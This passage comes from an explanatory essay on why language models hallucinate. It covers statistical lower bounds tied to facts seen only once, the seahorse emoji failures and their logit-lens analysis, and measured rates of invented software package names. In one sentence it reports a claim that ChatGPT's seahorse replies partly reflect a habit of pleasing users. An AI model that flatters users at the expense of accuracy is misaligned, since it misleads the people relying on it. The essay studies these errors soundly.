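where *n* is the number of training documents and *M̂F* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. The result assumes that the documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, that each contains at most one fact, and that none contains an error. It also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, and that the model generates text without a prompt. Calibration here applies to whole statements rather than tokens. Statements that the model generates with probability *z* should make up, on average, a share *z* of natural text. The bound holds for any learning algorithm, so a better network design would not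 remove it.

### Generating text and judging whether it is valid

Kalai and colleagues extended this argument by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid. They divide the plausible strings into a set *V* of valid strings and a set *E* of errors. The training distribution *p* contains only valid strings. The model's distribution is *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability *p̂* assigns to *E*.

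In the yes-or-no task, half of the test strings come from *p* and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a string *x* whenever *p̂(x)* is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors. Let err_iiv be the share of test strings that it judges wrongly. Kalai and colleagues' Corollary 1 is that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

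Here |*V*| is the number of valid strings. The last term is δ = |*p̂(A)* − *p(A)*|, where *A* is the set of strings the model accepts. It is the gap between how often the model's output falls in *A* and how often text from the training distribution does.

The inequality comes from counting the two kinds of mistake the model can make on the test. It can accept an error, which means it generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, or it can reject valid strings because it gives them too little probability. If the valid strings it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model must also put about 30% of its own probability on strings it rejects. The valid strings among these can have a total probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the 30% must be on errors. The factor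 of 2 comes from valid strings and errors each making up half of the test.

This test labels errors, which pretraining never does, but it uses the labels only to score the model, not to train it. Corollary 1 therefore does not show that a lack of labelled errors causes hallucination. Adding labelled errors to the training data would also do little to prevent hallucinations about arbitrary facts. For example, one of Kalai and colleagues' labelled errors gives Colin Merivale's birthday as 29 August. Ruling out that date leaves 364 others, and a model would need 363 more such labels to find the right one.

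### Why calibration matters

Without the term δ, Corollary 1 would apply equally to every model. With it, a model can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should keep δ small. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every string in *A* by a factor *s* and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to *s*, at *s* = 1, is

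$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A)$$

and δ is the size of this derivative. If δ is not zero, a slight change in *s* would lower the loss, and a flexible enough model should learn to make it. This condition is weaker than full calibration, because it concerns only one probability threshold. Anyone who can sample from the model and from the training data can estimate δ by comparing the share of each sample that falls in *A*.

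### The bound for birthdays

Theorem 2 in the same paper applies the argument to prompts. Each prompt *c* is a question with one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the other questions. Learning one person's birthday therefore gives no information about anybody else's. The training text gives the correct answer to *c* with some fixed probability and otherwise says "I don't know", which counts as valid. There is only one way to write each answer. *E_c* is the set of wrong answers to *c*, and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning algorithm then produces a model for which

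$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where min |*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ again measures miscalibration, now averaged over the questions.

For birthdays, each question has 364 wrong answers. If the singleton rate is 0.2 and there are 100 million training examples, then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 0.2 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}} - \delta \;\approx\; 0.2 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \;\approx\; 0.18 - \delta$$

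A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The theorem also guarantees that some efficient algorithm produces a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in this example, so the lower limit is nearly as high as it could be. The lower limit is much weaker with less data, falling to about 0.08 − δ with a million examples. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the theorem gives no useful limit.

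A model can still avoid every error by abstaining. Suppose it follows the training distribution when it has seen the answer to a question and says "I don't know" to every other question. In this example, about 20% of the time it will abstain where text from the training distribution would have given an answer, so δ is about 0.2 and the lower limit on its error rate falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar system that combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. In a separate, non-statistical argument, they say it persists in finished assistants because tests reward guessing.

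### Which inventions the bound covers

The number of wrong answers matters a great deal. "Does this article exist?" has only one wrong answer, so the second term of Theorem 2 is 2/1 = 2. Since the singleton rate cannot exceed 1, the lower limit is always negative and the theorem tells us nothing. Theorem 3 in the paper does cover such questions. It applies when each question has exactly one valid reply, so that abstaining is not an option, and at least *C* possible replies:

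$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

Here 𝒢 is the family of yes-or-no classifiers obtained by giving the model any parameters and any probability threshold for accepting an answer, and opt(𝒢) is the lowest misclassification rate in that family. With two possible replies, the error rate is at least opt(𝒢).

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must treat them alike. If the two prompts are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, whatever its parameters are.

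A modern network can take the whole question into account. Because opt(𝒢) is the lowest error rate that any choice of parameters could achieve, it may be close to zero for a network large enough to store the names of most real things. Theorem 3 would then allow an error rate close to zero. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect a large model to affirm that a nonexistent article is real. Srinivas and colleagues found that a probe could usually tell real names from invented ones, which also suggests that many of these errors are avoidable.

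The result is different when a model has to supply a name or a title. There are so many plausible wrong titles that the second term is almost zero, and a calibrated model would have to make many errors if the singleton rate were high. This fits unprompted naming well if many real items appear only once in the training text.

Kalai and Vempala doubt that many publications appear only once in training data. Researchers list their papers on CVs and institutional web pages, and several competing indexes are meant to be complete, so most references should appear more than once. They conclude that models have no statistical need to invent references, except perhaps to very recent work. They suggest that limited capacity may be the cause instead, since a model's parameters have to store much besides article titles. Their assumption about how often references appear is plausible, but they did not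 count them. The bound could still apply strongly to obscure papers if most of them appear only once in the actual training data.

Theorem 2 assumes that every question has a correct answer among the possible ones, so it does not cover questions about nonexistent items, such as "Who wrote the crab article?" Kalai and Vempala mention a similar made-up prompt, which asks for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami", and they treat misleading prompts as a separate source of hallucination. Their bound was meant to show that a calibrated model would hallucinate even without such prompts.

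### Testing the bound in small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the singleton rate and calibration affect hallucination. They first used bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from the film database IMDb. They varied how often the examples repeated and trained each model on 10,000 of them. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%.

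The theory predicts that hallucination increases with the singleton rate, but the observed slope was only about half of what Kalai and Vempala's bound requires of a perfectly calibrated model. Miscalibration lowers the bound, and the models' miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly. Repetition also makes facts easier to learn for ordinary reasons, so this experiment cannot show that the statistical argument is the only explanation.

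They then kept the singleton rate fixed and changed the calibration by giving extra weight to some true examples. In some cases, extra weight on about 6% of the data halved the bigram models' rate of false statements. They also tried this on larger networks, which they fine-tuned on synthetic biographies. The singleton rate was about 28%, and they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40% in T5-small, a small Google model. Its recall of facts when prompted didn't get worse, but it didn't gradually improve either, as it would have with ordinary training.

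These results matter for the hypothesis about missing negative examples because hallucination fell even though the models received only true statements. Miao and Kearns think the extra weight shifted probability from uncertain facts to facts the model had learned well. This shift resembles Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, which keeps its output valid by restricting it to a smaller part of the language. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might produce the repeated facts too often.

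The method gave mixed results on GPT-2, which generates text from left to right and has the same broad design as most current assistants. Repeating examples early in training reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%, but repeating them late increased hallucinations. Worse calibration alone therefore does not reduce hallucination, and where the model moves the probability seems to matter. All the networks were small and old by current standards, and the biographies were artificial. The study is also not fully independent of the theory, since the initials and affiliations of the two reviewers listed in its 2026 journal version match Kalai's and Vempala's.

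### Whether enough data could make hallucination negligible

Some arguments that hallucination is inevitable do not involve singletons. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a diagonal argument from the theory of computation. Since every language model is a computer program, one can list all possible models and define the correct answers so that every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that infinitely many inputs can still have a tiny total probability. They prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns an empty string for any other input. The proof requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the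 length of the inputs. With a 27-character alphabet and inputs of up to 20 characters, it requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They use this program only to show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors of real models.

Their result is consistent with the singleton bound. With that much data, the program would have seen almost every question users are likely to ask, so the singleton rate would be close to zero and the bound would permit an error rate close to zero. Suzuki and colleagues set Kalai and Vempala's result aside as a case in which the training data and the real world follow different distributions. But Kalai and Vempala's argument does not require such a difference, because the training documents are drawn independently from the same distribution that defines calibration.

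Suzuki and colleagues also assume that every training input comes with an acceptable answer. If users often ask who wrote the crab article, the training data will therefore include that question with an acceptable reply, such as that no such article exists. Their memorising program would answer correctly because its training data already contained that reply.

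## The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji. This is easier to establish than most claims that something doesn't exist, because the Unicode Consortium, which sets the standard for the characters that phones and computers exchange as text, keeps a complete list of emoji. In 2025, however, several leading models answered that there was a seahorse emoji, and some printed a series of other animal emoji while trying to produce it.

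### What Unicode contains and what people remember

Unicode rejected a formal proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018, according to the AI researcher Theia Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*. The next release, version 18.0, is scheduled for September 2026 and does not add one either. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji 18.0 Alpha Repertoire* announced that its technical committee had approved the new emoji for that version. Emojipedia's *Draft Emoji List for 2026/2027* counts 19: a cracking face, a monarch butterfly, a pickle, a lighthouse, a meteor, an eraser, a net with a handle, and leftward and rightward thumbs that each come in a default colour and five skin tones. The Consortium bars a declined emoji from resubmission for four years, so the 2018 rejection stopped blocking new proposals in 2022.

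Many people nevertheless remember using a seahorse emoji. *Reinstate the Seahorse Emoji to Our Keyboards*, an online petition, calls on Unicode to bring it back. *Long time no sea* (2026), a blog post on the history of emoji, reports that people can describe it in detail, as small, with a curled tail and usually facing left. A false memory that many people share is called a Mandela effect.

People misremember other emoji besides the seahorse. *The Seahorse Emoji Disappeared from iPhones, but Did It Ever Actually Exist?* quotes a moderator of a Reddit forum on the subject, who says that posts about missing emoji began in 2016 and 2017 with a hiker, a robber and a swordfish. The article dates the first claim about a seahorse to 2021.

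A real seahorse pictogram once existed, though very few of the people who remember a seahorse emoji can have seen it. *Long time no sea* reports that it appears in the manual for a Japanese word processor from 1988, the Toshiba Rupo JW 95F. It takes the dragon's place among the animals of the zodiac, probably because the Japanese word for seahorse literally means "the dragon's lost child". The emoji sets that the Japanese phone companies SoftBank and NTT DoCoMo introduced in 1997 and 1999 had no seahorse. Some people may instead remember a real picture that was never in Unicode, such as a sticker or a custom emoji from a messaging app.

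### How chatbots answered in 2025

Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first reports of strange chatbot replies to October 2024. The replies became widely known in September 2025, when X users posted ChatGPT's attempts to produce the emoji. Vogel then repeatedly asked several models whether a seahorse emoji exists, yes or no. GPT-5, Claude and others consistently answered yes.

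When users asked for the emoji itself, the replies varied more. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, an informal test built within days of the posts on X, collected 60 replies from six models and used another model to judge them. The criteria included whether a reply first claimed that the emoji exists, insisted more than once, and ended by saying that it doesn't. The site combines the judgements into a "delusion score", but the average of 123.67 is hard to interpret without a scale, so the sample replies are more useful.

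Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, wrote that there was a seahorse emoji, printed a long-necked dinosaur and added that it "depicts a seahorse", without correcting itself. Mistral Small 3.2 printed a unicorn, identified it as one and then wrote that Unicode had no seahorse. In SeahorseBench's record of one run, Kimi K2 printed a unicorn and then a horse three times, rejecting each in turn, before it concluded that no official seahorse emoji exists. Another reply named the dolphin repeatedly, with remarks such as "I'm stuck" in between.

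In these replies, the model makes two separate errors. It claims that the emoji exists, and then it prints the wrong animal. It could make the first error without the second by answering "yes" and stopping there. The second error is easier to explain.

### How a model prints the wrong animal

At each step, a model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, or vector. Each of its layers adds to this vector, and the final version, *h*, goes to the output layer. The output layer holds a vector *wᵢ* for every token and computes the token's score as a dot product:

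$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is high when they are large in the same places. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes an explanation by Brian Huang. To output the word "hello", a model has to build a vector similar to the output layer's vector for "hello". For a seahorse emoji, he says, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji". No token matches that vector, so the model outputs the closest one.

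As a toy example with made-up numbers, suppose that vectors have only three entries, which stand for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and that the model has built *h* = (1, 1, 1).

| Token | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The word "horse" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the seahorse emoji existed, it would get a probability of about 0.53. Without it, the fish and horse emojis get about 0.42 each, and the word "horse" gets 0.16. These emojis become more probable only because a better candidate is missing. The output layer has no separate way to signal that nothing fits.

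Spicker (2026) gives a longer version of this account in *The Model Has No Seahorse* and argues that a model outputs the nearest token with the same confidence as an exact match. The mechanism does not imply equal confidence. In the toy example, the probability is split evenly between two animals, whereas one good match would have received most of it. A program that could see the probabilities might therefore detect some of these failures, but a user who sees only the chosen emoji could not.

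A missing token also doesn't quite explain the model's failure, because many models split rarer characters into bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and can write any character by combining them. The standard encoding writes the tropical fish as F0 9F 90 A0 and the horse's face as F0 9F 90 B4, so a model that produces these emoji byte by byte chooses between them only at the last byte. It could also write a sequence to which Unicode has assigned no character, but no sequence means "seahorse". Such a model could even write an emoji that Unicode adds after its training, if the prompt showed it which code point to use, so Spicker is wrong to suggest that a model can never do this.

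Once the program has added the wrong emoji to the text, the model processes it like any other input. The model can't delete the emoji, but it can then predict a correction such as "wait, that's a unicorn", because a unicorn doesn't fit a sentence about a seahorse emoji. If it goes on to write "the real seahorse emoji is", it again has to follow those words with an emoji that doesn't exist, and the failure repeats. Van der Meulen, a commentator quoted by Know Your Meme, suggests that models correct themselves this way because statements followed by corrections are common in training text. This is a guess, but it would explain why the replies resemble a person's slip of the tongue.

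The loop often ends with the correct answer. After three or four failed attempts, "there is no seahorse emoji" is a natural way to continue the text, even for a model that would have answered "yes" at the start. A correct ending is therefore weak evidence that the model had the right information all along.

### Looking inside with the logit lens

Vogel supported this explanation with a technique called the logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a forum post about GPT-2. Normally the output layer is applied only to the final vector. The logit lens applies it to the vector from an earlier layer *ℓ*:

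$$\hat{p}^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

Here *W_U* is the table of all the token vectors *wᵢ*, and "norm" is the rescaling the model usually applies before its output layer. The result shows which token the model would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. According to Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, early layers often give common or locally plausible tokens, middle layers may give partial guesses, and late layers usually give the token the model finally produces.

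For a real emoji such as the tropical fish, the late layers should settle on it. According to Spicker, Vogel found that for the seahorse, the late layers built something that functioned like "seahorse" plus "emoji", which the output layer then turned into a different emoji.

The lens can show only existing tokens, and none of them stands for the seahorse emoji. It can show tokens related to seahorses and to emoji, but a researcher has to infer that the model has combined the two ideas. This inference is reasonable here because models often print animals related to the sea or to horses.

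The output layer is also trained to read only the final vector. An earlier layer may store information in a form the output layer cannot read, so an unhelpful result does not mean the information is absent. Researchers have tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, which learns a separate adjustment for each layer. Neither lens shows that the model uses the information displayed. To test that, a researcher could wait until a model is about to output a fish emoji, replace the part of the vector that represents "fish" with one for "seahorse", and check whether the model produces the same wrong animals it usually gives when asked for a seahorse.

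The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders don't have for GPT-5 or Claude, so the explanation for those models rests on their similar output and broadly similar design.

### Why the output layer does not explain "yes"

Spicker argues that the seahorse error is not an ordinary hallucination, because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output fails. He is right that the model represents seahorses and emoji correctly, but whether Unicode has a seahorse emoji is also a fact about the world, and a model that answers "yes" gets that fact wrong.

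Vogel's yes-or-no question separates the two errors. "Yes" and "no" are both ordinary words, and the output layer can produce either one, so a missing emoji cannot explain why the model picks "yes". A model that answered "no" would also have no reason to attempt the emoji. The false belief therefore comes first, and the output failure follows from it. ("Belief" here just means that the model consistently answers "yes".)

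Spicker also says that no amount of factual training data could fix the problem. Such data could not give the model a seahorse emoji to print, but it could teach the model to say that none exists, which is all a user needs.

### Three explanations of the belief

Vogel suggests that models may have copied the belief that a seahorse emoji exists from the many people who hold it, or that both people and models may have generalised from the other sea creatures in Unicode. The hypothesis about missing negative examples adds a third possibility, that the training text contained too few statements that no such emoji exists.

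Each explanation has to account for why the models did not learn from the emoji's absence. People use emoji constantly, so a real seahorse emoji would appear many times in the training text. Its complete absence should have been almost conclusive evidence that it doesn't exist, by the Bayesian calculation in the section on training text. The mathematical bound for facts seen only once doesn't explain the error, since even unpopular emoji appear in many copies of the official list.

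Models may have copied people's false memories. The emoji itself never appeared in the training text, but the phrase "seahorse emoji" did, often in posts by people who were sure they had used it. These posts go back to 2021, early enough to be in the training text of models from 2025. This explanation still needs evidence that the false claims outweighed the corrections. Journalists who covered the false memory also corrected it. LatestLY, for example, reported that many people remembered the emoji, then said it had never existed. But a correction may have little effect if the article first describes the false claim at length. Slocum and colleagues found that a notice at the top of a false document hardly weakened a model's belief in plausible claims, and a seahorse emoji is very plausible.

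Generalisation could produce the belief even if nobody had ever mentioned a seahorse emoji. Unicode has a fish, a tropical fish, a blowfish, a shark, a dolphin, a whale, an octopus, a jellyfish, a coral, a crab, a shrimp and a seal. Suppose a learner knows of these 12 and estimates the chance that the next sea creature has an emoji with Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating a probability from *k* successes in *n* cases:

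$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{12+1}{12+2} \approx 0.93$$

The learner has counted only successes. People use the animal emoji that exist, but they rarely list the creatures that lack one, such as the anglerfish and the sea cucumber. If the learner also knew of 12 equally familiar creatures without an emoji, its estimate would fall to 13/26, or 0.5. Real models do not apply this formula, but any learner that generalises from successes alone risks the same error.

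Unicode has fewer than 4,000 emoji, and a large model has room to memorise them all, so an explanation based on generalisation must also account for why the model relies on a general pattern instead. The model may have learned each emoji mainly from sentences that use it, which would teach it when to write a dolphin emoji but not which emoji exist. To conclude that the seahorse is missing, it would have to compare the name with the whole list, and ordinary next-token prediction rarely requires that.

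A shortage of statements that the seahorse emoji doesn't exist cannot by itself explain why models believe it does. If it could, models would assert the existence of every missing emoji that nobody has denied, such as a gearbox. Something else must make a seahorse emoji seem likely, and the shortage can explain only why the mistake went uncorrected. The seahorse is also a poor example of such a shortage, because people have denied the existence of this emoji more often than that of almost any other missing emoji.

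The loss function's implicit negative evidence is also weak here. When somebody writes about seahorses and adds a fish emoji, training can't lower the score of a seahorse emoji, because there isn't one. The training text also gives the model little practice at answering "no" when asked whether an emoji exists, since people rarely ask about emoji they can see are missing.

The explanations are compatible. People's false memories may also come from generalisation, as they also misremember a swordfish emoji, which would belong to the same category of many real emoji. If so, models could have copied the belief from people, formed it in the same way, or both, and they would answer "yes" in every case.

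### Tests that could separate the explanations

The simplest test is to ask models about absent emoji that nobody claims to remember. A model that has only copied people's memories should affirm the seahorse and the swordfish, which people do claim to remember, but not the anglerfish. A model that generalises from sea creatures should affirm all three. A gearbox would serve as a control, because a model that affirms it too may simply be biased towards "yes". Futurism's *In Its Confusion* attributes ChatGPT's seahorse replies partly to a habit of pleasing its users, which this control would help to check. The test should also include real but rarely used emoji, so that a model that answers "no" to anything unfamiliar does not look accurate.

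Researchers could ask older models about the emoji in version 18.0 instead of inventing new examples. These include a lighthouse and a pickle, which somebody had wanted enough to propose but which, like the seahorse, were not in Unicode before their approval.

Informal trials offer weak evidence of generalisation. One user reported in 2025 that a version of GPT-5 claimed an igloo emoji existed and offered a house next to an ice cube, but in a different chat mode it denied that the emoji existed. There is no well-known false memory of an igloo emoji. However, one person's result with one emoji cannot show how common such claims are, and the difference between modes suggests that hidden instructions or settings affect the answer.

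Researchers could test the other two explanations more directly with an open model whose training text is public. They could count the passages that claim a seahorse emoji exists, those that deny it and those that only mention the phrase. If claims greatly outnumbered denials, copying would be more plausible. If there were almost no claims and the model still answered "yes", copying could not be the main cause. Researchers could then add denials to the training text and retrain the model. The case for a shortage of denials would be strongest if a modest number changed the model's answer about the seahorse and also its answers about other nonexistent emoji that the new text never mentioned.

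An easier test is to compare a model's answers in different languages. The false memory seems to have spread mostly in English, so copied claims should influence answers more in English than in a language where few people have discussed it. This test is imperfect because models share information between languages.

Comparing base models with assistants would show whether post-training contributes. Copying and generalisation both happen in pretraining, so under either explanation a base model should already give "yes" a higher probability than "no" when asked whether a seahorse emoji exists. If it gave "no" the higher probability and the assistant trained from it answered "yes", post-training would be responsible. The prompt would need careful wording, because a base model might continue a question about an odd emoji as a joke or a quiz. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for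 the seahorse emoji, or a count of the relevant training text.

Another case suggests that models do sometimes treat unfamiliarity as evidence that something doesn't exist. Spicker describes a Reddit thread in which users asked models about "ununderstandable", a rare but properly formed English word, and some models confidently denied that it was a word. He could not verify every report, but if they are accurate, the models rejected a real word they had seldom seen while accepting an emoji they had never seen. The difference might be due to how much people had written about each, or to how many similar words or emoji the models had seen, although English has plenty of words that begin with "un-".

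### How models answer in 2026

By the spring of 2026, several major models had stopped claiming that the emoji exists. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a page on which the AI company Opper lets models debate the question, records votes from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro. In a copy from May 2026, all five chose "no". Each voted only once, from a menu that also offered "yes" and "maybe", so the result is weak evidence of how often they would answer correctly in an ordinary chat. It conflicts with Spicker's statement in March 2026 that models almost never say there is no such emoji. Some of the replies that Artificial Analysis collected in late 2025 had already stated that the emoji doesn't exist, although another offered a merman as the seahorse.

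Not every model had changed. In another of Opper's debates, online by June 2026, Kimi K2.5 claimed that Unicode 11.0 had added a seahorse at code point U+1F9AD. Another model pointed out that this code point belongs to the seal, which Unicode added in version 13.0. The exact code point and version number make Kimi K2.5's false answer look more trustworthy than a plain "yes".

Newer models may have learned to say "no" from the online discussion of 2025, which produced many more denials that the emoji exists. But developers may also have corrected the error in post-training, since it had embarrassed them in public. Reasoning before the final answer could also help, because a model can make the failed attempts in text that the user doesn't see.

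In a vote that Opper recorded, Sonar Pro quoted Emojipedia's statement that there is no official seahorse emoji, "nor has there been one in the past", and mentioned discussions on the forum Hacker News. The answer has numbered citations, so the model probably found these pages through a web search. If so, the discussion supplied the missing negative statements when the model answered, not during training.

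The discussion also added false statements to the web. Articles about the failure reproduce chatbots' claims that the emoji exists. *Seahorse emoji*, a short web page that was online in July 2026, says the emoji "absolutely" exists and tells doubters to install the latest emoji fonts. A person will probably recognise this as a joke, but in pretraining it is one more passage that says the emoji exists.

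Researchers could test what the newer models learned by turning off web search and asking successive versions of the same model whether there is a seahorse emoji and whether there is a swordfish emoji. The 2025 discussion was mainly about the seahorse, so if a newer version denies that emoji but still claims there is a swordfish, it has probably learned a correction for one famous case. If it denies both and still recognises real emoji, its developers have probably improved something more general.

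## Invented software packages and functions

Programmers often build on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. A package's application programming interface, or API, consists of the functions it offers, their names, and the inputs, called arguments, that each one accepts. Python programmers mostly get packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from one called npm. The command "pip install <name>" downloads whatever package PyPI has under that name. Each registry is a complete list of its packages, as Unicode's is of emoji, but it is far longer and changes every day because anyone can register an unused name.

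A language model writing code may name a package that isn't in the registry, or call a function that doesn't exist in a real package. Researchers have measured these errors more thoroughly than most other fabrications because a program can check for them.

### From real names to a missing one

Developers tend to name functions by regular rules, which help users to guess them. The Python library for SQS, Amazon's message-queue service, includes these functions:

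| Action | For one message | For several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Send | `send_message` | `send_message_batch` |
| Delete | `delete_message` | `delete_message_batch` |
| Change visibility | `change_message_visibility` | `change_message_visibility_batch` |
| Receive | `receive_message` | none |

There is no `receive_message_batch`, because `receive_message` can already fetch several messages. But someone who knew only the other rows would expect it to exist. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave 0.93 for the next sea creature emoji, gives a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8 here.

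A model can invent the function `receive_message_batch` by adding "_batch" to the real name `receive_message`, and both parts are common in real code. But each time the training data contains a call to `receive_message`, an opening bracket follows the name, so training lowers the probability of "_batch" at that point. The model gets many such corrections for a popular function and very few for an obscure one. If these corrections matter, models should make more mistakes with obscure functions.

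Package names follow looser conventions. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, gives the example of `yaml_parser`, a plausible name for a package that reads YAML files. A model might suggest it, but PyPI has no package by that name. A package's name can also differ from the names of the modules it contains. Programmers install `scikit-learn`, for example, but their code imports `sklearn`, so a model can write correct code and still give the wrong install command.

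### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models. Three were commercial (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 13 were open, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. The models wrote 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. The other half were coding tasks that Llama 2 wrote from descriptions of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each language's registry.

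Import statements name modules rather than packages, so the researchers collected package names from install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages would help with the original task. They checked every name against lists of all PyPI and npm packages as of 10 January 2024 and counted any missing name as a hallucination.

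Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. Some of the individual results were:

| Model | Invented packages, Python | Invented packages, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 13.63% | 27.45% |
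| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 16.53% | 17.12% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.12% | 35.71% |

Models that suggested a wider range of packages tended to invent more of them. The GPT models mostly kept to a smaller set of well-known packages.

A registry check misses some errors. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for a Python package that extracts tables from PDF files. The right package is `tabula-py`. A model may instead suggest `tabula`, which exists but only formats text tables and was last released in 2012. Spracklen and colleagues' method would count `tabula` as correct.

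In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026. He confirmed that a name was missing with two separate queries to the live registry, which he repeated at least 12 hours later. He also used creation dates to exclude packages that already existed when a model named them. The share of package names that did not exist ranged from 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini). DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, scored 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this small group.

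The best result was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier, but the two studies are not strictly comparable. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models for lists. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

Small models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, including some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist.

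### What repeated names show

Spracklen and colleagues tested how often a false package name is just an accident of random sampling. They took 500 prompts that had led to an invented Python package and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back more than once for 58% of the prompts, including 43% for which it came back in all ten runs. For 39%, it never came back.

If a model gives a certain name with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the name will appear in all ten with probability *p*¹⁰. This is about 0.001 for *p* = 0.5 and reaches one half only when *p* is about 0.93. Most of the names that came back every time must therefore have had a very high probability for that prompt, which reflects a stable tendency of the model that random sampling cannot explain. The names that never came back are more consistent with chance, since a name with a probability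 of 0.05 will be absent from all ten runs about 60% of the time.

The 43% may be higher than an ordinary user would see. In the main experiment, the open models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. If the repeated runs used the same settings, the lists could not have varied much. However, the low temperature also makes chance an even less likely explanation for the invented packages.

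Higher temperatures increase the error rate. For the OpenAI models it rose slightly between 0 and 1 and then sharply, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5 at the maximum of 2. Some open models allow a temperature of 5, and near that setting they named more invented packages than real ones. But when the researchers stopped the models from choosing improbable tokens, the rate rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, always picking the most probable token lowered the Python rate from 24.7% to 19.3%, so random sampling was responsible for only about a fifth of the inventions there.

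A model that repeats a false name could have learned it from somebody's mistake, or it could be applying the same wrong pattern every time. The repetition does not show which explanation is correct.

### Naming patterns

Packages for the programming language Go provide clear evidence that models extend naming patterns. Go programmers identify a package by a web address, usually on github.com. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models usually gave a real domain but often got the rest of the address wrong, and that more than half of their github.com addresses did not exist. The models had learned the general form of an address and filled in the part they hadn't learned.

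Churilov found 104 package names that all five of his models invented. Four begin with "@ember/", the prefix for modules of Ember, a JavaScript framework. Programmers import modules with such names, but Ember ships them inside its main package, so nobody can install them separately. Churilov suggests that the models extended the convention from imports to install commands. He also suggests that tutorials and forum posts may refer to packages by informal names, in which case the models would be copying people's errors. Either explanation, or both, could account for all five models inventing the same names.

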